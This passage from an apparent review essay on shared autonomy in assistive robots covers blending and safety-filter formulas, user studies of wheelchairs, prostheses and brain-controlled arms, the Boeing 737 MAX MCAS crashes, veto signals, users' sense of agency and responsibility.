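Here u_user is the user's command, u_robot is the command the program would give on its own, and u is the result. The weight α ranges from 0, which gives the user full control, to 1, which gives the program full control. If a wheelchair user asks for 0.9 metres per second, the program's command is 0.3, and α is 0.5, the chair moves at 0.6. The same formula can mix forces or positions, according to the review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025).

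The weight can stay fixed or change from moment to moment. Many programs raise it as their estimate of the user's goal becomes more certain, and others raise it as an obstacle comes closer. A designer can also set it by the user's ability, so that someone with a weak grip gets more help. *Using Machine Learning to Blend Human and Robot Controls for Assisted Wheelchair Navigation* (Goil, Derry and Argall, 2013) describes an early example, a wheelchair that varied how much control its user had. Guptasarma and Kennedy cite this wheelchair for its blended steering.

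Confidence about the goal is hard to earn when the user's signal is poor. Suppose a wheelchair user has been heading for the kitchen and suddenly pushes the joystick towards the bathroom. The push may be a change of mind or a spasm. If the program treats it as noise, the user ends up in the wrong room, and if it obeys every such push, it gives no help. Song, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trajectron V2*, call this the action-noise dilemma and treat it as a problem of probability:

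p(i | u, c) ∝ p(u | i) · p(i | c)

In this formula, i is the intention, u is now the user's command, c is the surroundings, and ∝ means "is proportional to". An intention is more likely if it was likely beforehand and if a person with that intention would often give this command.

Suppose the kitchen has a probability of 90 per cent and the bathroom 10 before the user pushes toward the bathroom. Users who want the bathroom push that way 80 per cent of the time. If a user with a steady hand who wants the kitchen pushes that way by mistake only 2 per cent of the time, one push raises the probability of the bathroom to 82 per cent. For a user whose spasms cause the same mistake 30 per cent of the time, one push raises it to only 23 per cent. This user has to push toward the bathroom three times in a row to raise its probability above one half, even if each mistake is independent of the last.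 The calculation is correct, but it requires more pushes from users who have more difficulty pushing accurately.

Averaging can also fail when both commands are sensible. If a pillar stands in the middle of a corridor, the user may steer to its left while the program plans to pass on the right. Either path is safe, but an equal blend goes straight into the pillar. Song and colleagues propose that the program consider several paths and blend the user's command with the path that best matches it.

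### A filter that limits the speed of approach

Many safety filters use a *control barrier function*, a number that is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. For a wheelchair facing a wall, it can be

h = d − d_min

where d is the distance to the wall and d_min the smallest gap the designer allows. Merely keeping h positive would let the chair drive at full speed up to the limit, where it would have to stop instantly. The filter therefore restricts how fast h may shrink:

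dh/dt ≥ −γ · h

The constant γ determines how quickly the chair may use up its remaining margin. If the chair drives straight at the wall with speed u, h shrinks at exactly that speed, so the condition becomes

u ≤ γ · (d − d_min)

Of the speeds that satisfy this condition, the filter selects the one closest to the user's command by minimizing (u − u_user)².

With γ = 1 per second and d_min = 0.3 metres, the speed limit at 1.5 metres from the wall is 1.2 metres per second, so a command of 0.9 metres per second passes unchanged. At 0.8 metres, the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and the filter cuts the command to that speed. The table compares the filter with a blend in which α is fixed at 0.5 and the program's own command is to stop.

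| Distance to the wall | User's command | After the filter | After the blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 0.9 m/s | 0.9 m/s | 0.45 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.9 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.45 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.9 m/s | 0 m/s | 0.45 m/s |

The blend halves the speed before there is any danger, and still moves the chair at 0.45 metres per second when the chair should have stopped. A designer could fix this by raising α to 1 as the chair approaches the wall. In this simple case, the filter is also such a blend, because cutting the speed from 0.9 to 0.5 metres per second amounts to mixing in a stop command with α = 0.44. The filter calculates the smallest α that keeps the chair safe, whereas a confidence-based blend sets α from a guess about where the user wants to go.

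A user who holds the joystick forward first notices the filter 1.2 metres from the wall. Three seconds later, the chair is less than 5 centimetres from the limit and moving forward at less than 5 centimetres per second. The limit, d_min, keeps the chair at least 0.3 metres from the wall. This is a nuisance if the user wants to reach a light switch, so the user needs a way to reduce d_min.

The condition also assumes that the chair can change speed as quickly as the formula requires. With γ = 5, the filter would not act until the chair was 0.48 metres from the wall. A chair that brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, like the one in the earlier examples, needs 0.27 metres to stop from this speed, so it would stop 9 centimetres inside the forbidden gap. A larger γ gives the user more freedom, but the chair must be able to brake harder for the mathematical guarantee to hold.

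### Early and gentle, or late and hard

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested how the timing of a filter affects drivers. Eighty-three people raced a car around a simulated Silverstone circuit. For 29 of them, the filter did nothing until the last possible moment, then took over the steering, throttle and brake completely. Another 29 had a filter that acted earlier, choosing the command closest to the driver's own that still kept a learned measure of safety from falling too quickly. The remaining 25 drove without help.

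The early filter altered the driver's input during 30.3 per cent of the drive, compared with 19.7 per cent for the late filter, but its changes were smaller. They averaged 0.184, against 0.305 for the late filter, on a measure that combines the changes to all three controls. Drivers with the early filter felt significantly more in control than those with the late one, and not significantly less in control than unassisted drivers. They also left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers, although the difference in collisions was not significant. Both filters used the same learned estimate of danger, so the difference in how drivers felt must come from how the filters intervened.

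This result complicates Guptasarma and Kennedy's rule. The late filter follows the rule more closely because it obeys the driver for as long as it can, but it weakens the feeling of control that an augmentative robot is supposed to preserve. The early filter corrects drivers who might still have corrected themselves. A designer should therefore prefer the late filter if the user's authority matters more, and the early filter if the user's experience does. Racing drivers are near the limit most of the time, so small corrections may suit them better than they would suit a pilot, who rarely needs any. In *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, Altunkaya and Özkol (2025) deliberately make the filter act late and with full force.

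Which command counts as "closest to the user's command" also depends on how the designer measures closeness. Oh and colleagues put steering, throttle and brake on the same scale from −1 to 1, so a change of 0.2 to the steering counts as much as a change of 0.2 to the brake. But a driver may resent a change to the steering and not mind some extra braking, so the smallest change by the filter's measure can be the one the driver likes least.

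The two methods also work together. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) first blends the commands for a robot arm and then filters the result, so that even the average of a left turn and a right turn has to pass the safety test. In simulations and a virtual-reality study with ten participants, this reduced the time the arm spent too close to obstacles. Participants trusted the arm more and felt that it interfered less. The guarantee is only approximate, because the program satisfies the safety condition to within a small numerical error at each step. A filter also doesn't choose which way to go round the pillar, so the robot may stop in front of it.

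### What the user studies found

Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, also compared a filter with unassisted control. Their filter uses an invariant set instead of a barrier function. This set contains all combinations of position and speed from which permitted commands can keep the robot safe forever, and the program computes it before driving starts. During driving, the filter picks the command closest to the user's that keeps the robot inside the set. Because the set accounts for speed, the filter allows for the robot's stopping distance.

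The 66 participants used a joystick to steer a small circle through an on-screen maze, once with the filter and once without, and half of them started with the filter. With the filter, nobody hit an obstacle, and participants finished faster, even though the times without it included only collision-free driving. They also reported less effort and frustration. One wrote that the filter let them take shorter and more aggressive routes.

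With the filter, participants also agreed more strongly that the circle "accurately followed my actions". Taken literally, this is backwards, because the filter changed some of their commands, whereas without it the circle carried out every one. Participants may have been judging whether the circle went where they wanted, and a robot that corrects commands can do that better than one that obeys them. If so, the rating doesn't measure how much authority the user kept.

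People who started with the filter took longer when they later steered alone, which Chaubey and colleagues see as a possible sign of reliance. Oh and colleagues also warn that long exposure to their filter might keep drivers from learning to drive without it.

Blending has a less consistent record. Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, examined what happens when a program is sure of the user's goal but bad at reaching it. Their remedy is to set the weight by both kinds of confidence:

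α = σ(5 · (g · b − 0.4) − δ)

The program's confidence about the goal is g, and its confidence in its own ability is b. The disagreement δ runs from 0, when the user's and the program's commands point the same way, to 1, when they are opposite. The function σ turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. To estimate b, the program generates four possible movements for the same scene and measures how widely they scatter and how jerky they are.

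If g is 0.9 and the commands agree, a program that ignores its own ability takes 92 per cent of the control. If it takes its ability into account and b is 0.2, its share falls to 25 per cent. But a program that is completely confident on both counts keeps 88 per cent of the control even when the user pushes in the exact opposite direction. That contradicts the rule that a user with information and time must prevail. In the experiment, the program rarely kept much control while the user disagreed, but the formula does not prevent it from doing so.

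Twelve participants used a controller in each hand to steer a small robot arm that placed and stacked cubes and LEGO bricks. Each person completed 16 trials, one for each combination of four methods, two tasks and two sets of objects, for a total of 192. A trial counted as a failure if it wasn't finished within two minutes.

| Method | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Weight set by goal and ability | 92% |
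| Manual control | 83% |
| Weight set by goal alone | 44% |
| Equal blend | 10% |

The best method did better than manual control by only four trials out of 48, and participants always used manual control first, so practice could explain the difference. Practice cannot explain why the other two methods did much worse than manual control, since participants also used those later. The results are good evidence that help from an incapable robot is worse than no help, but weaker evidence that help from a capable robot is better than steering alone. Participants gave manual control the highest average rating, 3.96 out of 5 against 3.66 for the best blend, although that difference was not statistically significant.

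None of these three experiments tested the people who would depend on such a device. Most of Chaubey and colleagues' participants were students, engineers or researchers, and Oh and colleagues recruited at their university. Many users of a wheelchair-mounted arm have a single joystick and must switch between modes, for instance from moving the arm across a table to raising it. *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* cites earlier research which found that selecting modes takes up much of the time spent on a task. A program that infers the goal from smooth two-handed steering may do much worse when mode switches interrupt the user's commands.

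Sessions of a few minutes cannot show whether people will lose skills over a year, switch the help off after a week, or stop noticing it. Mistakes also had little consequence, because a participant who hit an obstacle in the maze reappeared at the last goal. The program had the exact position of every obstacle, so it could not brake for one that did not exist. In a real corridor, a robot can mistake a shadow or a reflection for an obstacle.

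### Needless and missed overrides

Because a robot relies on sensors, it can make two kinds of error. It can act when no harm was coming (a needless override), or do nothing and let harm occur (a missed override). Reducing one error usually increases the other, so someone has to decide how probable harm must be before the robot acts.

Let p be the probability that harm is coming, H the harm that an override would avert, and C the cost of a needless override. If the robot acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) · C, because it pays C only when there was no danger. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p · H. Acting is better when

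p · H > (1 − p) · C

which gives

p > C / (C + H)

If scraping a door frame is twice as bad as a needless stop, the chair should stop only when the probability of a scrape exceeds one third. If falling down a staircase is a thousand times as bad, a probability of about 0.1 per cent is enough.

The values that go into this simple formula are complicated. H covers only the harm that the override can still prevent, so it is smaller when the robot acts too late to do more than reduce the harm. C includes any danger that the override itself creates, such as a car behind that cannot stop in time. C also includes what the interruption means to the user, so an engineer who counts only the lost seconds will set C too low. The formula adds up harms to different people as if they were interchangeable, and it ignores whether the user has knowingly accepted the risk.

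When dangers are rare, most overrides may be unwarranted, just as most warnings may be false alarms. Suppose 1 in 10,000 approaches to an obstacle is dangerous, and the program detects 99 per cent of the dangerous ones but also raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the harmless ones. In a million approaches, 100 are dangerous and the program catches 99 of them. It also stops the chair in 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless approaches. Only 99 of the 10,098 overrides, about 1 per cent, are warranted.

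Whether this is acceptable depends on H and C. After an alarm, the probability of harm is about 1 per cent, so stopping is justified only if the harm is more than 101 times as bad as a needless stop. By this test, the chair may stop for a staircase but not for a door frame. Mill allowed people only to warn someone whose danger was not certain, so his demand, if it applied here, would rule out the stop at the staircase too. The threshold permits that stop because a short stop does so little harm, even though the chair will interrupt about a hundred users for each one it saves. Letting the user cancel the stop by repeating the command keeps C low and makes this trade-off easier to defend.

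A second sensor can greatly improve these figures. If it is as accurate as the first, its errors are independent of the first's, and the chair stops only when both signal danger, the program catches 98 of the 100 dangers and raises about 100 false alarms. Nearly half of its overrides are then warranted, though it misses one more danger per million approaches than it would with one sensor. Two identical cameras that both miss a glass door do not provide this improvement, because their errors are not independent.

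### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

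On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The flight-control program MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control, according to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019). All 189 people on board died. Whenever the pilots used the switches that move the tail, MCAS paused for five seconds, then started again if the reading was still high. The pilots' resistance was strong evidence that the override was a mistake, but the program did not use it.

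The pilots could not recognise MCAS, which Boeing had left out of their manuals and training. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and landed safely.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted movement of the tail. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House of Representatives transportation committee, 2020) puts the assumed response time at four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the nose-down movement but not the sensor failure that caused it. On the real flights, the false reading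 also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so the pilots had to work out which of several alarms to deal with first.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false reading, killing 157 people. Boeing had told airlines about MCAS by then, so the crew had some information about the system, but they still lacked the means to recover. According to the preliminary report of Ethiopia's accident investigators (2019), the crew switched off the tail's motor but could not move the tail by hand. The motor later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

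Before the aircraft returned to service in the United States in 2020, Boeing changed the three features that had made the override dangerous. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot push harder than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column.

### The robot needs better information than the user

Guptasarma and Kennedy's rule depends on whether the user has information and time, but not on what information the robot has. It therefore cannot distinguish a user who has overlooked a danger from one who sees no danger because there is none. In both cases, the program reports a threat and the user does not respond. MCAS, for example, could not have distinguished a pilot about to stall from the pilots of Flight 610.

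The rule should also allow an override only if the robot has better information than the user about the particular danger. The user's lack of information does not justify an override if the robot lacks the same information. A wheelchair with a working rear sensor meets the condition when its user reverses towards a step while looking ahead. The wheelchair does not meet the condition when its sensor mistakes a patch of sunlight for an obstacle and the user is looking straight at the patch.

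The robot can usually measure distances and speeds more accurately than the user, but the user usually knows better what they want. When a robot arm stops short of an object, the program may have measured the distance perfectly without detecting that the user means to touch the object.

A program's confidence is a poor test of whether its information is good. The method of Du and colleagues lowers the robot's share of control when its planned movements vary widely, which helps with unfamiliar objects. But a sensor that constantly reads 21 degrees too high gives a steady signal, and four movements planned from it could match and all be wrong. The program has to compare its measurement with an independent one, and treat a user's continued resistance as evidence that the measurement may be wrong.

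When the measurements disagree, the robot should normally carry out the user's command and report the fault. A device that cannot safely stop helping, such as a balance exoskeleton, can at least limit its push to a force the wearer can resist. The 737 MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its sensors disagreed, but because of how the software was written, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display that most airlines had not bought.

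## Routine movements left to the robot, and taking back control

A user with the information, time and means to direct every movement may still not want to. Someone carrying a tray with one natural and one prosthetic hand could turn the artificial wrist by tensing a forearm muscle, but would rather watch where they are going. Guptasarma and Kennedy allow the robot to take over such routine movements, provided the user can return to direct control at any moment. Because this exception rests on the user's choice, it covers only what they have chosen to leave to the robot, and only while they can take back control.

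### The comparison with practised skills

Guptasarma and Kennedy write that autonomy is justifiable for practised skills, such as tying one's shoelaces while talking, where a person could direct each finger but has no wish to. Transparency must still be "readily accessible", they add, in case the user wants conscious control. They borrow the word "takeover" from research on automated cars, where it means that the driver starts the transfer of control from the vehicle. For prostheses, they want the robot to reduce mental effort but consider it "imperative" that the user can overrule any autonomous control.

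The comparison with practised skills helps explain how a limb can do some things by itself without feeling foreign. People who type quickly don't feel that their fingers are disobeying them. The comparison works less well when something goes wrong. Someone tying a shoelace feels it go slack if it snaps, and stops, but the user of a prosthesis with an automatic wrist may notice a mistake only when soup spills from the bowl. People also develop their own skills through practice, whereas the robot's routine comes from an engineer or from recordings of other people's movements, so users may know only roughly what they have agreed to. They therefore need feedback about what the robot is doing and a quick way to stop it.

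### A prosthesis that follows the other hand

Guptasarma and Kennedy give the example of a system that Volkmar, Dosen and colleagues built around a commercial prosthetic hand and described in *Improving bimanual interaction with a prosthesis using semi-autonomous control* (2019). The hand has two grips and a rotating wrist, which the user controls one function at a time through two electrodes on the forearm. To switch from closing the hand to turning the wrist, the user has to tense one muscle strongly and release it quickly. A similar contraction of the opposing muscle changes the grip. Lifting a box with both hands therefore involves several pauses.

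Volkmar and colleagues added a motion sensor to the prosthesis and another to the natural hand. Their program then works as follows:

1. It waits for a movement. If only the natural hand moves, the program stores that movement for half a second in case the prosthesis follows.
2. From the timing and direction of the movements, it decides whether the user is using the prosthesis alone, reaching for something with both hands, or passing an object from the natural hand to the prosthesis.
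3. Vibrations on the arm indicate which of these it has detected.
4. In a two-handed task, the program turns the prosthetic wrist to match the natural hand. If both hands are reaching and the natural palm faces up, it also opens the prosthesis flat, as for carrying a tray.
5. The user closes the prosthesis by tensing a muscle. After an object has changed hands, the automatic control ends. When both hands hold the object, the program keeps turning the wrist to follow the natural hand.

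Muscle control always has priority, so the program moves the prosthesis only when the user's muscles are not operating it.

Eight people without limb loss used the prosthesis to move a box, a ball, a tray and a pipe between shelves. A round of seven movements took a median of 65 seconds with the program and 87 seconds with muscle control alone. Participants rated their workload at 47 with the program and 63 without it. Three of them also did the task with their own hands and took 17 seconds, so the program removed about a third of the extra time that the prosthesis required.

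The program misjudged 4.4 per cent of the movements, or one every three and a half minutes at the pace of this test. Volkmar and colleagues saw participants correct the program only after such mistakes, but did not measure this. The experiment is therefore good evidence that delegation saves time and effort, but it hardly tests the return to direct control. That return would matter more in daily life, where the two hands often move differently. Volkmar and colleagues give the example of opening a jar, with one hand on its side and the other on the lid.

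Even with the priority rule, returning to direct control may be harder than it seems. If the wrist turns the wrong way while the electrodes are set to close the hand, the user has to make the switching contraction before correcting it. If the program activates whenever the muscles are idle, it may turn the wrist back as soon as the user relaxes, much as MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX kept reactivating. Once the user has corrected the wrist, the program should not move it again until they put the object down or ask for help again.

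### Newer prostheses and brain-controlled arms

Research prostheses now do more of the grasping. *Continuous Semi-autonomous Prosthesis Control Using a Depth Sensor on the Hand* (Castro and Dosen, 2022) describes a prosthesis with a single depth sensor on the back of the hand. Its program sets the grip, opening and wrist angle according to the side from which the user approaches an object. *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026) describes autonomous grasping as shifting decisions about what, how and when to grasp from the user to the controller. Other designs leave some of these decisions with the user. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes one in which a camera guides the wrist towards the object, while the user stays involved in switching between phases and in the final grasp.

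At the University of Utah, Marshall Trout and colleagues added pressure and proximity sensors to a commercial prosthetic hand so that each finger finds the object by itself. Four people who were missing a hand used it to pretend to drink from a cup. Trout said they could grasp the cup "very reliably" with this help, but crushed or dropped the cup every time without it (Michigan Public, 2025). Users reported less mental effort and no extra physical effort, but the long-term benefits still need testing (Nature Asia, 2025).

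The difference is even larger for brain-controlled devices. The 2026 review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a system by Lee and colleagues in which a program helps interpret brain signals and steer a robot arm. A paralysed participant could not complete a task of picking up and placing objects without the program, but succeeded 93 per cent of the time with it.

These users lacked the means to do the task themselves, so returning them to direct control would only lead to more crushed cups. A useful way for them to take back control is a command to stop, let go or choose a different object, which the program still helps to carry out. Guptasarma and Kennedy's condition assumes that the user can control the robot well enough alone, and fewer users will be able to do that as devices become more capable.

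### Which decisions to keep

A program can often determine how to hold an object, but it is harder to detect when the user wants to let go. In *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures*, Zaman, Shi and Jiang (2026) tested a prosthetic hand that uses a wrist camera and touch sensors to grasp and release objects by itself. Such programs typically treat closeness to a surface as a sign that the user wants to put an object down, which makes it difficult to hand the object to someone in mid-air.

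Twelve people, one of whom had a limb difference, picked up and put down a ball, a box and a mustard bottle in three modes. In autonomous mode, the program did everything. In hybrid mode, the program grasped, but the user triggered the release by flapping an elbow, which a motion sensor on the upper arm detected. In manual mode, the same gesture triggered both the grasp and the release. Participants who could not decide between two modes split their vote.

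| Mode | Successful grasps | Successful releases | Feeling of control (1–5) | Preferred for daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 93% | 78% | 2.25 | 4.5 of 12 |
| Hybrid | 91% | 96% | 3.25 | 4.5 of 12 |
| Manual | 95% | 96% | 4.17 | 3 of 12 |

The modes did not differ significantly in grasping, but releases were significantly more reliable when the user triggered them. For this hand, then, it makes sense to delegate the grasp but leave the release to the user. In hybrid mode, however, some participants found the automatic grasping unsettling, others found it tiring to repeat the gesture for every release, and one was sometimes confused by the mix of automatic and user-triggered actions.

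### What a usable way back requires

The user needs a signal they can produce reliably. In a separate test with 15 people, an elbow flap or a shoulder shrug worked at the first attempt about 95 per cent of the time, and a wrist shake worked 88 per cent of the time. One failure in 20 is tolerable when the hand is putting down a ball but not when it is squeezing someone's finger. The signal must also suit the user's body. The participant with a limb difference could still rotate the end of his forearm, and preferred this to all three standard gestures because it was quick and small.

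A signal's meaning should not depend on what the robot is doing. Zaman and colleagues also built a mode in which the gesture immediately reverses the hand's current action. The participant with a limb difference tried it informally and preferred it to the other modes. But if he flaps his elbow to open the hand just as the program starts to open it, the gesture closes the hand instead. Separate signals for opening and closing would avoid this, but the user would have more to learn.

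The delay in taking back control also has to be short enough to prevent the harm. Zaman and colleagues estimated informally that triggering the release by gesture added one to two seconds to a grasp-and-release cycle. A cup dropped from one metre reaches the floor in less than half a second, so the gesture cannot correct a mistaken release. The robot should wait for the user's agreement before an action that is hard to undo and happens faster than the user can stop it, as hybrid mode does for the release.

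During the switch, the robot needs to stay in a safe state, which rarely means being off. A hand that holds a bottle should keep holding it, a wheelchair on a slope should brake, and an exoskeleton should keep supporting the leg. In hybrid mode, the program lets the user open the hand only after the fingertip force has risen and levelled off, which indicates a secure grip. This protects the bottle, but if the hand has closed on a child's finger, the grip has to become firm before the user can open the hand. A command to let go should work at any stage of the grasp.

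The user should not have to work against the program. One way to prevent this is to have the user and the program control different joints, which Farhadi and colleagues call parallel control. Volkmar and colleagues' system partly does this, with the program preparing the wrist and the user closing the fingers. Where both can move the same joint, the program's share of the command has to fall to zero when the user takes over, because the user would still have to work against any share that remained.

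### A veto for devices that read brain signals

People who control a robot through brain signals may not have a hand free to press a stop button. In *Help, hope, and hype*, Clausen, Fetz and colleagues (2017) propose that every semi-autonomous brain-controlled system should include a veto signal that lets the user stop the robot. They mention a device that users can stop by moving their eyes. In their view, a device's safety depends on how reliable the veto signal is and on the conditions under which it can reduce the risk.

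Veto detection has to be very reliable because the program checks for a veto constantly. Suppose it checks the signal ten times a second and wrongly detects a veto in one check out of 1,000. It will then stop the arm every 100 seconds on average, even if the user never wants it to stop. If the program instead waits until three checks in a row indicate a veto, random errors almost disappear and the delay grows by only 0.2 seconds. But a disturbance that lasts half a second will be detected as a veto in all three checks, so the real improvement may be much smaller.

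A second signal from the brain is also hard to obtain. A 2025 review, *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, reports that researchers have proposed various brain "switches" but have not yet integrated them smoothly into live control. Many systems instead let the user select a task, which the machine carries out automatically. This saves the user effort but makes it more important that they can cancel the task.

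People with complete locked-in syndrome cannot move even their eyes, so they cannot use eye movements as a signal. It would be safer for their robotic arm to move in short steps and continue only after they signal agreement. This would be slow, but if a signal were missed, the arm would stay still instead of continuing to move.

Clausen and colleagues add that a user could be liable for failing to use the veto, just as a driver may be responsible for failing to brake. If the veto is unreliable, the robot could injure someone despite the user's attempt to stop it, and the user could then be held liable because they cannot show that they tried.

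### When a veto meets a protective override

Guptasarma and Kennedy's principles conflict when a user vetoes a robot's action while it is protecting someone. They want prosthesis users to be able to overrule any autonomous control, but they justify protective action by treating the user's input as unreliable when there is no time to respond. By that reasoning, a veto during an emergency is also unreliable.

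This conflict mostly disappears when the robot's action is brief. The wheelchair in the earlier example brakes to a stop in one second, before a surprised user could respond. A push on the joystick during that second is probably left over from the old command or caused by fright, so the chair can ignore it. After the stop, a repeated command should release the chair, as it does at an unseen step.

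Longer actions are more difficult. An exoskeleton may stop its wearer from taking a step for several seconds, and a robot arm may keep away from a shelf because its camera has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle. In such cases the user's resistance may be the best evidence that the robot is wrong, as the pilots' resistance was on Lion Air Flight 610. A veto signal separate from the ordinary controls would help, because a frightened user may keep gripping the joystick but is less likely to press a second switch by accident.

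However, the veto should not always stop the robot immediately. If a robot arm is pulling a pan of hot oil away from a child when the user signals a stop, stopping halfway could leave the pan within the child's reach. The arm should finish moving the pan to a safe place and then wait. This exception must stay narrow, because a designer could describe almost any movement as too dangerous to interrupt.

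### What delegation does to the sense of agency

Delegation can weaken the feeling of being the one who acts, even when it works well. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes an experiment by Berberian and colleagues (2012) in which participants changed an aircraft's heading in a simulator to avoid a conflict with other traffic. They chose a heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it, with up to four levels of automation for these steps. They then estimated the time between the button press and a message that the manoeuvre had succeeded. The more the system automated, the longer the interval seemed. In the intentional binding measure, a longer perceived interval suggests a weaker sense of agency.

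Automation does not always reduce the sense of agency. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) asked people to follow a moving target with a joystick-controlled cursor. Their sense of agency grew with the level of automation and declined only when automation exceeded 90 per cent. One plausible explanation is that these participants kept steering while the automation improved the result, whereas Berberian and colleagues automated decisions as well. If so, a prosthesis that adjusts its fingers while the user guides the hand should reduce the user's sense of agency less than one that decides when to grasp.

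The same result is also a warning, because designers can make users feel more in control without giving them more control. The title of *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* suggests one way, which is to have an object respond to the user's action in a way that has no bearing on the task. For example, a wheelchair that clicked at every touch of the joystick might make its user feel more in control even while it followed its own route.

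Users who freely choose to delegate a task to a robot may still feel less agency over it. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people had a weaker sense of agency when they ordered others to act than when they acted themselves. The same may be true of commands given to machines. In another experiment from the same review, participants felt more agency when they had more options to choose from. Letting users choose between several modes might therefore restore some of the agency lost through delegation, although neither experiment tested this with a robot.

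### How much autonomy users want

Preferences differ so much that no single setting will suit everyone. Guptasarma and Kennedy cite Erdogan and Argall (2017) on powered wheelchairs and Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2017) on joystick-controlled robot arms as evidence of this variation. The twelve votes in Zaman and colleagues' study were also divided. Autonomous mode tied for first place, although it was the least accurate and made participants feel least in control. Some of its appeal may have been novelty, since several participants were fascinated by how human the hand's movements looked.

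The participant with a limb difference felt most comfortable with manual mode because it was predictable, but said he would prefer autonomous mode for daily use if it became more reliable. One person's answer cannot represent all prosthesis users, but it shows that a preference for manual control may be a judgement about the quality of current automation. Trout told HealthDay (*Improved bionic hand has a mind of its own, researchers say*, 2025) that nearly half of all users abandon their prosthesis, often because of poor controls and the mental effort required. For some of these users, the alternative to delegating movements to the hand is not using it at all.

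The user should therefore be able to decide, task by task, what to leave to the robot. Someone may be happy to let the program rotate the wrist but always want to control the release of a hot cup themselves. Farhadi and colleagues describe systems that infer the user's fatigue or engagement and adjust the amount of help accordingly. A tired user may well want more help, but the user has not chosen it just because the robot infers fatigue, so the robot should offer the help and wait for the user to accept it.

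### Control without commands

*Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit control, in which an autonomous robot adapts to the user's natural behaviour and the user feels in control without giving any explicit input. The paper re-examines participants' comments on two robots that feed people. One works with glasses that detect head movements, chewing and speech, and brings the next bite when the user seems ready. The other monitors the user's face and adjusts how fast it approaches and how close it comes.

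The proposal has clear advantages at the dinner table. A person who has to signal for every bite keeps interrupting the conversation, whereas the first robot waited while people were talking. One participant with a motor impairment said, "I'm in control of the meal". Among comments on how responsive and intuitive the robots were, 11 of 15 about the first robot and 13 of 15 about the second described a feeling of control. These proportions leave out participants who did not mention the subject, and only two of the 43 people in the two studies had motor impairments.

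Some participants preferred to open their mouth as a deliberate signal. One said that delaying the robot with the glasses meant "coming up with something" to influence it. Others felt they had to keep unnaturally still, and the robot sometimes missed that a person was still chewing. These complaints show why implicit control alone does not meet Guptasarma and Kennedy's condition. If the robot waits only while the user chews, a user who has had enough must pretend to chew instead of giving a command.

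An explicit stop would solve this problem, and the robot could still time the bites by itself. Gupta and colleagues mention a user safety override as an optional feature, but it would be required under Guptasarma and Kennedy's condition. The stop could be a button, a spoken word or a turn of the head, depending on what the user can do. A robot that feeds someone on its own is closer to a helper than to an augmentative robot, so their condition was not written for it. But its user needs a stop at least as much, because someone who cannot lift a spoon cannot push the robot's spoon away either.

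## Does transparent control make the user responsible?

A working stop command protects a robot's user, but it also gives others a reason to blame the user when the robot hurts someone. Guptasarma and Kennedy write that transparency of action and transparency of perception, if designers can achieve them, "transfer moral responsibility to the operator". They treat this as a direct consequence of the rule about information and time and give no further argument.

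Saying that responsibility "transfers" to the user implies both that the user becomes responsible and that whoever was responsible before, presumably the designer, no longer is. The first claim is much easier to defend than the second.

### Control and knowledge

Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, excuses people for what they do under force or in ignorance. Someone carried off by the wind is moved by force, and a man who fires a catapult when he only wanted to show how it worked acts in ignorance. Later philosophers turned these excuses into two conditions, holding that people are responsible for an action only if they controlled it and knew what they were doing.

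Transparency of action roughly matches the control condition, and transparency of perception roughly matches the knowledge condition. A prosthetic hand that closes by itself is outside the user's control, like the wind, and a user who backs a wheelchair towards an unseen step acts in ignorance. The man with the catapult fits less neatly because he could see everything around him but failed to predict what the machine would do, and Guptasarma and Kennedy count that prediction as part of transparency of action.

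*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) summarises a more detailed account of control by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998). A person has *guidance control* of an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. People with severe agoraphobia may see that someone in the street needs help and still be unable to go out, so their decision does not respond to the reason they recognise. A process is a person's own if they have taken responsibility for it, which includes seeing that others may praise or blame them for its effects. For example, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't shift the blame for the result to the coin.

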